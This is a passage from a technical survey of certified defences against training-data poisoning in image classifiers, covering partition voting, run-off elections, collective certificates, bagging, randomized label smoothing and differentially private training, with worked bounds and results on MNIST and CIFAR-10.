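For the second event, a class c has to overtake the runner-up in the first round (unless it is the runner-up) and then beat the winner when all the models choose between the two. The same edits may help with both steps, so the bound for c is the larger of the two requirements. E₂ is the smallest such bound over all classes c. The attacker may do best by taking votes away from the runner-up, so that a third class that does better against the winner reaches the second round.

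The run-off needs no extra training. Adding it to DPA raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 32.42% to 37.15% (k = 1,200, r = 500), on CIFAR-10 from 18.99% to 23.16% (k = 250, r = 40) and on traffic signs from 22.84% to 26.86% (k = 100, r = 20). The best gains over Finite Aggregation were similar, at 3.5 to 4.8 points. At small radii the run-off occasionally lowers certified accuracy by a fraction of a point, because a model that favoured a third class may choose poorly between the top two.

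Rezaei and colleagues report much larger gains, of 12 to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, when they combine the run-off with a boosted form of DPA that an anonymous reviewer suggested. Boosted DPA trains d networks with different random seeds on each partition and averages their scores to form one vote. An edit still affects one partition and therefore one vote, so DPA's certificate applies unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

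| Method | Networks trained | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA, d = 16 | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 39.29% | 25.97% |
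| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 16 | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Boosted DPA, d = 32 | 1,600 | 65.77% | 60.89% | 55.53% | 46.95% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

The 27-point gain is the rise from 19.93% to 47.61% at r = 20. Almost all of it comes from boosting, since the run-off adds only 0.66 points. Boosting also accounts for most of the 12.84-point gain on MNIST at r = 500 and the 13.79-point gain on traffic signs at r = 22, where the run-off adds 3.49 and 0.72 points. The run-off never adds more than 3.70 points to boosted DPA in any of the settings tested.

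The CIFAR-10 result for d = 32 is also hard to explain. Averaging more networks trained on the same images should bring diminishing returns. On traffic signs with k = 50, increasing the number of seeds from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy at r = 20 by less than one point, but on CIFAR-10 the same increase raised it by about 20 points. Some other difference in training may be responsible. If the last row is accurate, the median certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 18 or 19, twice that of DPA. With 16 seeds, it is between 10 and 14.

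### Collective certificates

The results so far are all pointwise, so they can understate a model's overall accuracy under a single attack, because the edits that change one prediction may not change another.

For example, suppose three models A, B and C classify three test inputs into two classes, and the attacker can control one model. A and B are right about the first input, B and C about the second, and A and C about the third. Each vote is 2 to 1, so changing one model's vote can flip any of the predictions, and pointwise certified accuracy is zero. But an attacker who controls A can flip only the first and third predictions, because A was already wrong about the second. Similarly, controlling B leaves the third prediction correct, and controlling C leaves the first correct. At least one of the three predictions therefore stays correct whichever model the attacker controls.

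Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, turn this reasoning into an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For DPA, there is one variable a_g per model, equal to 1 if the attacker controls model g and 0 otherwise. The program is:

maximise the number of test inputs whose prediction can change, subject to a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k ≤ r.

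An attack can change a prediction if some rival class c′ would win once every model the attacker controls voted for c′. Maximizing over attacks gives the largest number of predictions that one attack can change, and at least the remaining number survive any attack. Counting only the inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly gives a guarantee on accuracy. The maximum is exact when only the subsets and the votes are known.

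Solving the program is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into groups and solve the program for each group separately. The sum of the maxima is a valid but looser bound, because the attacker may now choose different edits for different groups. With groups of one input each, the bound reduces to the pointwise result.

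On CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint subsets and r = 10, pointwise certificates guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000, and the grouped program guaranteed 5,113. Running the program on the whole test set at once guaranteed 4,848, because the solver ran out of time and returned a loose bound. The solver did finish on a smaller two-class data set about electricity prices, with 20 support vector machines. At r = 2, the collective certificate cut the number of correct predictions that an attacker could change by about a third. Few predictions were at risk to begin with, so guaranteed accuracy rose only from 76.21% to 76.63%.

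Wang and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10 for a single edit by trying every partition in turn, and DPA's guarantee rose from 67.85% to 68.79%. A collective certificate does not identify which predictions will survive, so it suits a developer worried about overall accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also proposed hash bagging, which changes how bagging draws its subsets. Ordinary bagging draws them at random, so some examples land in many subsets by chance, and an attacker can target those. On CIFAR-10 with 50 random subsets of 1,000 images, the certificate fell to zero at a budget of 5.

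Hash bagging limits how many models each training example can affect. To form G subsets of about K examples each from N examples, it first uses one hash function to divide the data into ⌊N/K⌋ disjoint subsets. If G is larger than ⌊N/K⌋, a second hash function divides the whole data set again to produce more subsets, and so on. With N = 6, K = 3 and G = 3, the first hash function produces two subsets of about three examples, and the second produces the third subset. An edit can affect at most one subset per hash function, so here it affects at most two of the three models.

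With 50 subsets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, hash bagging needs only one hash function and is the same as DPA. Its pointwise certified accuracy at r = 5 was 58.64%, compared with zero for random subsets. Hash bagging also lets a developer choose larger or more numerous subsets than DPA allows, but this did not help in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Collective robustness was highest when the subsets just covered the data without overlapping, and it declined once an edit could affect two models. Hash bagging therefore improves on random bagging more than on DPA.

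### Using knowledge of the base classifiers

Every certificate above is black-box, meaning it ignores how the base classifiers learn, so with ten models the radius can never exceed five, however stable the models are. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, replaces the worst-case assumption about each model with a calculation. It covers only label flips and, like SS-DPA, relies on trusted images.

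For every base classifier i and every class c, EnsembleCert needs the smallest number of label flips in partition i that makes the classifier predict c. Suppose that nine of ten models vote "cat" and one votes "dog", and that "cat" wins ties. The attacker has to switch five models to "dog", so the black-box radius is 4. If switching any one of the nine takes 30 flips, the attack takes 150 and the radius is 149.

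In practice, the number of poisoned samples needed to switch a vote varies from model to model, and the smallest attack may involve a third class. Switching a "cat" model to "bird" narrows the gap between "cat" and "dog" by only one vote, but it may take far fewer poisoned samples than switching it to "dog". Finding the smallest attack is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items of different weight and value to reach a target. Each switch changes the gap by only 0, 1 or 2 votes, so the computation is fast, and its running time grows with the square of the number of models.

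The costs themselves are harder to find, because each flip changes the labels on which a model trains. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute them with a second method, ScaLabelCert, which relies on a known equivalence. An infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, a learner that classifies an input by comparing it with every training example. With two classes, labels y_i of +1 or −1 and a similarity Q(x_i, x) derived from the network's architecture, the score of a support vector machine of this kind is

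s(x) = Σ α_i y_i Q(x_i, x).

The weights α_i normally depend on all the labels, so flipping a label has indirect effects that are hard to trace. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that these effects disappear under strong regularisation. If the machine's cap on each weight, C, is so small that C · Σ_j |Q(x_i, x_j)| ≤ 1 for every training example i, every weight equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input, and flipping a label changes the sign of one term.

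The best attack is then to flip the most influential labels first. Suppose six training examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3 to the score, for a total of 12. Flipping the first label reduces the total to 2, and flipping the second reduces it to −6. No single flip can change the prediction but two can, so the exact radius is 1. Kernel regression, which corresponds to a wide network trained on squared error, works the same way because its weights depend on the images but not on the labels. With more than two classes, the method gives an exact radius for a single model. For the flip counts that EnsembleCert needs, it gives upper and lower bounds, which were nearly equal in the experiments.

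### The case against heavy partitioning

On CIFAR-10, strongly regularised kernel regression gave a median of 219 certified flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. The difference was greater on MNIST, with 356 flips for 12 partitions and 82 for 1,200.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, one support vector machine kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flipped labels (2% of the total), whereas a black-box certificate for 1,000 models cannot go beyond 500. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% when the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

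These results support the argument that partitioning can destroy stability that a learner already has. One label has little influence on a well-regularised model trained on 50,000 examples, but it has a great deal on one trained on 50, where the black-box assumption that a single flip can switch a model's vote is nearly true. Consistent with this, EnsembleCert's certificates converge to the black-box ones as the number of partitions grows.

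This holds only for learners that are already stable. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues weakened the regularisation on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 10,000, the trend reversed, and the median grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use their own base classifiers in the comparison with 1,000 partitions. Levine and Feizi had already reported a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions and the same kind of features, and 485 on MNIST with 1,200, both well above the figures for the small ensembles. A shared definition of the median would, if anything, widen the gap, because Levine and Feizi count all test images, while the paper by Mohgaonkar and colleagues counts only those that the model classifies correctly, which tends to raise the median. (Their poster, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning*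 (2026), describes it as a median over all test samples.) A developer therefore does not need a thousand models to certify a couple of hundred flips, but the larger medians published by the two groups still come from heavy partitioning.

The networks are also simpler than ordinary neural networks. For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use one hidden layer without a non-linear activation, on top of fixed features, so the network can compute only linear functions of those features. The certificate is exact for networks of infinite width. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's outputs differ from the support vector machine's by an amount that shrinks roughly as ln w/√w, and this bound holds only with high probability. Certifying an ordinary network requires another way to find the costs.

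### Bounding a whole training run

Abstract Gradient Training, a framework by Sosnin and colleagues, applies to networks of finite width. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter during training, chosen so that no permitted poisoning could push the parameter outside them. At each step, it bounds the gradients that the poisoned data could produce and widens the limits accordingly. After the last step, it computes the range of scores that each class could receive on a test input. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

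However, the limits keep widening during training. Suppose training uses all 100 examples at every step with a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker controls five of them, and clipping keeps each example's gradient between −1 and 1. The five can shift the average gradient by up to 5 × 2/100 = 0.1, and so shift a parameter by up to 0.01 per step. After 100 steps, the parameter could have shifted by up to 1. In practice the uncertainty is even larger, because the clean examples' gradients depend on parameters that are now uncertain too.

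Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who offer a competing method, say that the gradient bounds become useless within a few training iterations, especially with many classes, and that earlier evaluations covered only small fully connected networks. In their test on CIFAR-10, they used the bounds to certify a single linear layer trained for two epochs on fixed features, and ScaLabelCert certified more at every clipping level they tried. The two approaches can also be combined. When they used gradient bounds to supply the costs for EnsembleCert, a small ensemble of linear models had a substantially higher certified accuracy than under SS-DPA's formula. They tried only a few partitions because the bounds have to be recomputed for each number of flips.

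Exact methods avoid the looseness but work only on tiny problems. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, for example, applied a mixed-integer program to a problem with 100 points. LabelCert, the predecessor of ScaLabelCert, also solves a mixed-integer program and handles a few hundred labelled examples.

Better software may extend these limits, but the problem is hard even for linear classifiers. Suppose an attacker wants to flip as few labels as possible so that some linear classifier fits all the training data and gives the target input a chosen wrong label. For any classifier, the labels to flip are those it gets wrong on the clean data. The attacker therefore needs the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the clean data while giving the target the chosen label. Deciding whether a linear classifier can keep its mistakes below a given number is NP-complete, and the condition on the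 target does not make it easier. ScaLabelCert avoids this difficulty because its learner's weights are fixed before it receives any labels, so it does not search for the classifier with the fewest mistakes.

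## Certificates from random subsampling and label noise

All the voting schemes above need deterministic training. A developer can instead randomise the training data, train a model on each of many randomised copies and predict by vote. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, the attacker can't affect the vote much.

### Averaging over random label flips

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston et al., 2020) introduced the first pointwise certificate against any kind of data poisoning, covering label flips for linear classifiers. The paper adapts randomized smoothing, a defence against attackers who alter the test input. In the original method, the developer adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a vote. Two similar images produce similar collections of noisy copies, so a class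 that wins by a wide margin on one image also wins on the other.

This argument works for any function, including one that takes a training set and a test input, trains a model and returns its prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore add the noise to the training set. With two classes, they independently flip each training label with probability q. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever label is more probable over these random flips.

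Suppose an attacker has flipped r labels. The random flips can turn either the clean or the poisoned labels into any possible list of labels, but with different probabilities. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Labels that the attacker left alone contribute nothing, and each of the other r contributes the same amount, for a total of

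r · (1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q).

If the winning label has probability p, it still wins on any labels whose divergence from the original is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The certificate therefore holds for

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)].

For p = 0.99 and q = 0.4, the right-hand side is 19.9, so the radius is 19 flips. If q is 0.1 and p is unchanged, the right-hand side is 0.92, so the radius is zero. More noise gives a larger radius for a given p, but it also makes the labels less informative, which tends to lower p.

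In principle, the developer could estimate p by training thousands of models on randomly flipped labels. But this would take a lot of computation and could never show that p is close enough to 1. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, q = 0.0001 gave the best results for most attack sizes. By the formula, certifying 25 flips at that noise level requires the losing label's probability to be below about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

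Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by fitting a linear classifier with least squares. For a given test input, the classifier predicts 1 if a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ α_i y_i, is at least ½, where each y_i is 0 or 1. The weights α_i depend on the features of the training images and the test input but not on the labels, so random flips change the terms of the sum independently. The Chernoff bound then limits the probability that the sum ends up on the wrong side of ½. The certificate holds with certainty and needs no retraining, but the features must not depend on the labels that the attacker can flip.

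On Dogfish, certified accuracy at 25 flips was 80.83%, while a simple attack with as many flips reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.5%. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s with q = 0.3, certified accuracy at 500 flips was 74.70%, compared with 46.74% for the undefended network under attack. At 100 flips the undefended network did slightly better (91.63% against 89.18%), but a stronger attack might have lowered its score. On all ten digits, accuracy was below 60% even with a single flip, partly because the features came from a simple statistical method that did not use the labels.

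When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier on the 1s and 7s, its accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of the certified figure, so the certificates there can't be very loose. Replacing the divergence with an exact combinatorial calculation would certify about twice as many flips for the same p, but it can take a lot of computation. In a later article, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), Rosenfeld gives loans and parole as cases where a guarantee for each individual matters more than one for average accuracy.

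### The bagging certificate

Label noise offers no protection against inserted images. Jia and colleagues defend against these with bagging, which uses random subsampling. They draw k examples from the n training examples, uniformly and with replacement, and train a base classifier on them. (Here k is the subsample size, not the number of models as in DPA.) Let p_j be the probability, over all possible draws, that the resulting classifier assigns class j to the input x. Bagging predicts the class with the largest p_j.

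If an attacker alters a few training examples, most small subsamples contain none of them and produce the same classifiers as before. Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing to find how far the attacker can shift the class probabilities through the remaining subsamples.

The lemma gives the smallest probability an event could have under a new distribution when we know its probability under the original one. To construct this worst case, we add outcomes to the event in decreasing order of the ratio of their original probability to their new probability, stopping when the event reaches its known probability. No other event with the same original probability can have a smaller new one, because the outcomes with the highest ratios add the least new probability for a given amount of original probability. Adding outcomes in the opposite order gives the largest possible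 new probability.

Suppose there are ten training examples and each base classifier learns from two random draws with replacement. Of the 100 equally likely ordered pairs, 70 lead to the prediction "cat", 20 to "dog" and 10 to other classes. The attacker then alters one example. The 81 pairs that don't include that example are as probable as before. The other 19 are replaced by 19 new pairs that contain the altered version.

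In the worst case for "cat", all 19 lost pairs had led to "cat", which leaves it with 51. In the best case for "dog", it keeps its 20 pairs and gains all 19 new ones, for a total of 39, so "cat" still wins. With two altered examples, only 64 pairs are untouched. "Cat" could then fall to 34 and "dog" could rise to 56, so the certified radius is 1.

In general, a subsample avoids all r altered examples with probability (1 − r/n)^k. The attacker can take the remaining probability away from the winner and give the same amount to the runner-up. If the original gap between them is Δ, the prediction survives as long as

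2 · [1 − (1 − r/n)^k] < Δ.

Solving for r gives the radius for altered examples,

r* = ⌈ n · (1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/k)) − 1 ⌉,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. (The exact theorem also subtracts from Δ a rounding term of less than 2/n^k, which is negligible.)

For MNIST, n = 60,000. With k = 100 and Δ = 0.8, the formula gives 60,000 × (1 − 0.6^0.01) = 305.7, so the radius is 305 altered examples. If every subsample leads to the same prediction, Δ = 1 and the radius is 414, the maximum any vote can certify at this subsample size.

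Insertions and deletions change the size of the training set from n to some n′, and therefore the probability of every untouched subsample. Jia and colleagues' full theorem requires

(n′/n)^k − 2 · ((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^k + 1 < Δ

for every n′ from n − r to n + r. In the example with Δ = 0.8, the worst case is n′ = n, so the radius of 305 also covers any mixture of 305 alterations, insertions and deletions.

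An attacker who can only insert examples needs more of them, because all the original subsamples remain possible. The radius is then 353. If the attacker can only delete examples, the radius is 957, because deletion removes votes for the winner but creates no subsamples containing examples the attacker chose.

The theorem also allows the base learner to be random. Nondeterministic training would invalidate a DPA certificate, but it doesn't invalidate this one if the randomness does not depend on the rest of the training data. Preprocessing that uses the whole data set can still invalidate it.

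### Estimating the vote from a limited number of models

The MNIST example has 60,000^100 (about 10^478) possible subsamples, too many to compute the class probabilities exactly. Jia and colleagues instead train N models, each on a random subsample, and count their votes. They then replace the gap Δ with a conservative estimate, a lower bound on the winner's probability minus an upper bound on the runner-up's.

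The bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of vote counts. If 1,000 out of 1,000 models vote for one class, the true probability of that class is still probably below 1. The lower bound is the value below which a unanimous vote would be too unlikely to be plausible.

The developer chooses α, the acceptable chance of any error across the whole test set. Jia and colleagues use α = 0.001. Because they certify 10,000 test images from the same models, they apply the Bonferroni correction and divide α by 10,000, which allows each image a one-in-ten-million chance of error. These chances add up to 0.001, so the probability that any of the certificates is false is at most 0.001.

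This caution lowers the radius. Within each image, the method divides the permitted error again among the ten classes. If all 1,000 models vote for the same class, the lower bound on its probability is 0.9817, and the radius falls from 414 to 393. If 900 models vote for one class and 100 for another, the observed gap is 0.8, but the cautious estimate is about 0.68, so the radius falls from 305 to about 246. Training more models narrows the difference. Allowing a larger α has little effect, as Jia and colleagues also found in experiments.

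When the bounds on the two leading classes overlap, the method abstains, and the input counts as uncertified.

The certificate applies to the class that would win a full vote, meaning a vote among models trained on every possible subsample. The N trained models only estimate which class that is. An attack within the radius would not change the winner of the full vote, but it could make that vote so close that a sample of 1,000 models leads to an abstention. The estimate also works only if attackers cannot predict the subsamples. Attackers who know them in advance could alter examples that appear in unusually many of them, and so change the vote of the N models without changing the winner of the full vote.

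### In what sense the certificate is tight

Jia and colleagues prove that their radius, r*, is the largest possible without assumptions about the base learner. For any larger r, there is a learner with the given class probabilities, and a set of r changes to the data, for which the original winning class loses or ties. The proof requires that the bounds on the two leading classes be consistent with probabilities that sum to one, and that the rounding term be zero.

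The proof uses an artificial learner, in effect a lookup table that assigns a class to every possible subsample. It predicts the winning class for any subsample with the original version of an example that the attacker will change, and the runner-up for any subsample with one of the attacker's examples. A single altered digit among a hundred therefore always determines the prediction, which rarely happens with ordinary image classifiers.

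The theorem doesn't rule out larger certificates for particular learners or ones that use more information about the vote. Rose and Oprea list several learner-specific methods, including ones for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The radius depends only on the probabilities of the two leading classes, but a certificate could also use the kind of detail that Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election add to DPA.

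### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, with k = 100 and N = 1,000, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples, which the attacker may alter, insert or delete. For telling 1s from 7s, with k = 50, certified accuracy was 96.95% at 50 poisoned examples. In their comparison, a method that randomly flips pixels as well as labels had a certified accuracy of zero, also at 50 poisoned examples. That method counts every changed pixel or label separately, so replacing one image can count as 785 changes.

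The subsample size, k, involves the same trade-off as the number of partitions in DPA. Jia and colleagues found that a larger k increased ordinary accuracy but made certified accuracy fall faster as the attack grew. On MNIST, k = 30 allows certified radii of up to 1,370 altered images, compared with 414 for k = 100.

The trade-off is much harsher on CIFAR-10, where the experiments used k = 500 by default. Even if every subsample led to the same prediction, the radius would be only 69 altered images. With k = 100 it could reach 345, but 100 images, about ten per class, are too few to train a good network from scratch, as DPA's results on CIFAR-10 showed.

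Transfer learning, which reuses what a network has learned from other data, makes small subsamples more practical. Jia and colleagues took features from Inception-v3, a network pretrained on the large ImageNet photo collection, and trained only simple classifiers on the CIFAR-10 subsamples. With k = 100 and N = 1,000, this gave substantially higher certified accuracy than training from scratch. The certificate covers changes to the CIFAR-10 data only and is valid only if nobody has poisoned the pretrained network.

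### Random subsamples compared with disjoint partitions

For a fair comparison with DPA, the models in both methods should train on the same number of examples, since this largely determines their accuracy and hence the vote margin. Edits should also be counted the same way, since only DPA counts a replaced image as two.

On MNIST, subsets of 100 images correspond to 600 disjoint partitions. A margin of 0.8 means a lead of 480 votes, for instance 540 to 60. If the winner wins ties, DPA certifies 240 edits, and therefore 120 replaced images. The table compares this with the radii for bagging when the class probabilities are known exactly.

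| What the attacker does | Bagging, k = 100 | DPA, 600 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces images | 305 | 120 |
| Flips labels | 305 | 240 |
| Inserts images | 353 | 240 |
| Deletes images | 957 | 240 |

Most of the difference for replaced images comes from how the two methods assign examples. In DPA, changing an image can change its hash and move it to another partition, so one replacement can affect two models. In bagging, the new image takes the old one's place in the random draw and affects the same share of the subsamples as the old one did.

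Bagging also benefits when several poisoned examples land in the same subsample, because together they can still change only one vote. DPA's proof has to allow for an attacker who puts each one in a different partition. Levine and Feizi calculated this effect for 200 flipped labels among 60,000, with 50 labels per model. Random subsets expose 15.4% of the models to a flipped label, while disjoint partitions expose at most 16.7%. The margin needed for a certificate is twice that share, so it rises only from 0.308 with random subsets to 0.333 with disjoint partitions.

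Having to estimate the probabilities removes much of bagging's advantage. With 1,000 models, a vote of 900 to 100 certifies about 246 replaced images or flipped labels. This is still about twice DPA's radius for replacements, but for label flips the two methods are almost equal. DPA also needs only 600 models in this example, and its certificate has no chance of being false. If DPA's training is deterministic, the certificate applies directly to the models the developer deploys.

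Levine and Feizi note that bagging's published median radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than their own. However, their largest median radius, 509 edits on MNIST, covers only 254 replaced images and comes from smaller subsets. Which method is better therefore depends on the kind of attack, how many models the developer can train, and whether a small chance of error is acceptable. Hash bagging, described above, is a compromise whose subsets are deterministic but may overlap.

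### Why bagging is stable for any learner, and why that is not enough

Statisticians have used bagging since the 1990s to make unstable learners more stable, though not to defend against attackers. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) proved in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that bagging stabilizes any learner with bounded outputs, whatever the data. Their bagged model averages the outputs of its base models instead of counting votes.

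They call a learner (ε, δ)-stable if, for every data set and every test input, dropping one training example moves the prediction by more than ε for at most a share δ of the examples. Let π be the probability that a given example is in a random subsample. For outputs between 0 and 1, and in the limit of very many subsamples, bagging is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

δ · ε² ≥ π / [4(n − 1)(1 − π)].

With n = 60,000 and subsamples of half the data, π = 0.5 and the right-hand side is about 1/240,000. For ε = 0.02, this gives δ = 0.0104. Therefore, at most 625 of the 60,000 examples can change the prediction by more than 0.02 when dropped, even if the base learner is highly unstable.

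The reason is that examples enter the subsamples almost independently. An example is very influential only if the base model's output depends strongly on whether that example is present. One output between 0 and 1 cannot depend strongly on thousands of nearly independent events, so only a few examples can be very influential. Soloff and colleagues also show that the bound is optimal up to a constant factor. In simulations with 500 training points, bagged regression trees easily satisfied it, while a single deep tree was far less stable than the bound requires.

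Like hypothesis stability, this guarantee applies to a typical example, not one an attacker has chosen. Soloff and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learner that memorises its data and outputs 1 if the test input is in its subsample and 0 otherwise. Adding one copy of a new target input moves the bagged prediction from 0 to π, which is 0.5 when each subsample contains half the data. Dropping any other example has no effect.

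*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the result from one dropped example to m, but only for a new test input drawn at random. It therefore still does not cover an attacker who picks both the examples and the target.

Soloff and colleagues prove the kind of worst-case bound that a certificate needs. They show that one example can move the bagged prediction by at most π, and that no smaller bound holds for every learner. With 100 draws from 60,000 examples, π is about 0.00167. With π as the limit b on the effect of one edit, the rule from the first section (2rb < margin) certifies about 240 edits at a margin of 0.8, the same as DPA with 600 partitions.

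A certificate against arbitrary changes therefore requires subsamples containing only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi note that statisticians recommend subsamples of about half the data for the best accuracy. At that size, replacing one example affects half the models, which could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie.

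## Certificates from differentially private training

Voting over small subsets limits each example's influence by keeping it out of most of the models. A developer can instead train on all the data and add enough random noise to hide what any one example contributed. Computer scientists developed this idea, called differential privacy, to protect the people whose records are in a data set. Someone who inspects the trained model can learn very little about whether the data included a particular record. The same noise limits what an attacker can do, because an example that leaves almost no trace in the model can't have changed it much.

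### Differential privacy and group privacy

Suppose a randomised learner M returns a random model M(D) when it trains on D. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two training sets D and D′ that differ by one edit and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

D and D′ can swap roles, so the inequality limits changes in both directions. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome with a 10% probability on D has a probability of about 9% to 11% on D′. The parameter δ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that one example could make much more likely. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy and require more noise.

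Group privacy extends the guarantee to k edits. If we make the edits one at a time and apply the inequality at each step, the factors multiply and the allowances accumulate:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For 20 edits at ε = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and the allowance is about 61 times δ. Replacing an example counts as two edits if the privacy guarantee covers the insertion or deletion of one example, and as one edit if the guarantee covers replacement directly.

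### A limit on what the attacker gains

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this property to limit what any poisoning attack can achieve. Their attacker knows the training set, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the learner will draw. A cost C(θ) ≥ 0 measures how far a model θ is from what the attacker wants, for example the squared distance between its parameters and a target. Let J(D) be the expected cost after training on D. If δ = 0 and the attacker changes k items, then

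J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof writes the expected cost as an integral of tail probabilities, J(D) = ∫₀^∞ P(C(M(D)) > a) da. For each a, the models with cost above a form a set S, so one change to the training data can shrink the probability of S by at most a factor of e^ε. The integral therefore shrinks by at most the same factor, and k changes shrink it by at most a factor of e^(kε).

At ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 7 changes to halve the expected cost and at least 47 to cut it to 1%. At ε = 1, these minimums fall to 1 and 5. By the same argument, an attacker who wants to raise a loss can multiply its expected value by at most e^(kε) with k changes.

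A nonzero δ weakens the bound. If the cost never exceeds C̄ and s = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1), the limit becomes

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + s) − s,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With δ = 0 the attacker can never bring the cost to zero, but with δ > 0 the theorem no longer rules this out once k is large enough. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, C̄ = 1 and J(D) = 0.5, that happens at 86 changes. By then the bound without δ would already have fallen to 0.02% of the clean cost, so a δ this small does little damage until the guarantee is nearly worthless anyway.

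Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private linear models, but the attacks fell well short of the theorem's limit. In one test, at ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to steer a classifier trained on 317 synthetic points towards chosen parameters. The expected value of the objective it was minimising was 3.43 when it altered ten points and still 1.20 when it altered all 317. The theorem would have allowed an attacker altering all 317 to reduce that value by a factor of more than ten trillion. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack may have been too weak, or that the bound is loose because it ignores how the learner works. The noise probably also explains part of the gap, since a randomly perturbed model rarely matches the attacker's target exactly.

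Private learners are still vulnerable to larger attacks. On medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker pushed the predictions for a small cluster of abnormal cases towards "normal". On 1,598 wine samples, with ε = 1, altering 100 samples made a private model rate a poor wine much more highly. The theorem gives no protection in that case because e^(−100) is practically zero.

### A certified radius from repeated training runs

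A limit on expected cost doesn't tell a developer whether a particular prediction could change. To find out, let p_c(D) be the probability that private training on D produces a model that assigns class c to the input x. The models that do so form a set, so group privacy applies to this probability. With δ = 0, k edits can reduce the probability of the winning class A to no less than e^(−kε) · p_A and raise that of the runner-up B to no more than e^(kε) · p_B. Class A therefore stays ahead if

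k < ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε).

Suppose 90% of private training runs produce a model that labels x "cat" and 5% produce one that labels it "dog". Since ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.89, the right-hand side is 1.45 at ε = 1, which gives a radius of 1 edit, and 14.5 at ε = 0.1, which gives a radius of 14.

We get a tighter bound by applying the privacy guarantee to the event that the model does not predict "cat". This event has a probability of 10%, which k edits can raise to at most 0.1 · e^(kε), so "cat" keeps a probability of at least 1 − 0.1 · e^(kε). The table gives the worst cases at ε = 0.1.

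| Edits | Minimum for "cat", from the ratio | Minimum for "cat", from the complement | Maximum for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22.2% | 59.4% | 20.3% |
| 15 | 20.1% | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| 18 | 14.9% | 39.5% | 30.2% |
| 19 | 13.5% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The radius rises from 14 to 18. At ε = 1 it is still 1.

As in bagging, the developer must estimate the class probabilities from a limited number of models, each trained with fresh noise. With 1,000 models and the error allowance that Jia and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to at most 33 edits at ε = 0.1.

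The certificate applies to the class that wins across all possible training runs. A developer who trains and releases a single model has only a probabilistic guarantee. In the example, five edits leave at least an 83.5% chance that the released model predicts "cat". Eighteen edits are still within the certified radius, but the guaranteed chance falls to 39.5%, so a wrong answer is quite possible even though the certificate holds. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker chooses the poison before the learner draws its noise.

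### Private training of neural networks

Ma and colleagues attacked learners that add noise either to the training objective or to the finished parameters, with convex losses. For neural networks, developers usually use DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Include each training example in the batch independently, with a small probability γ.
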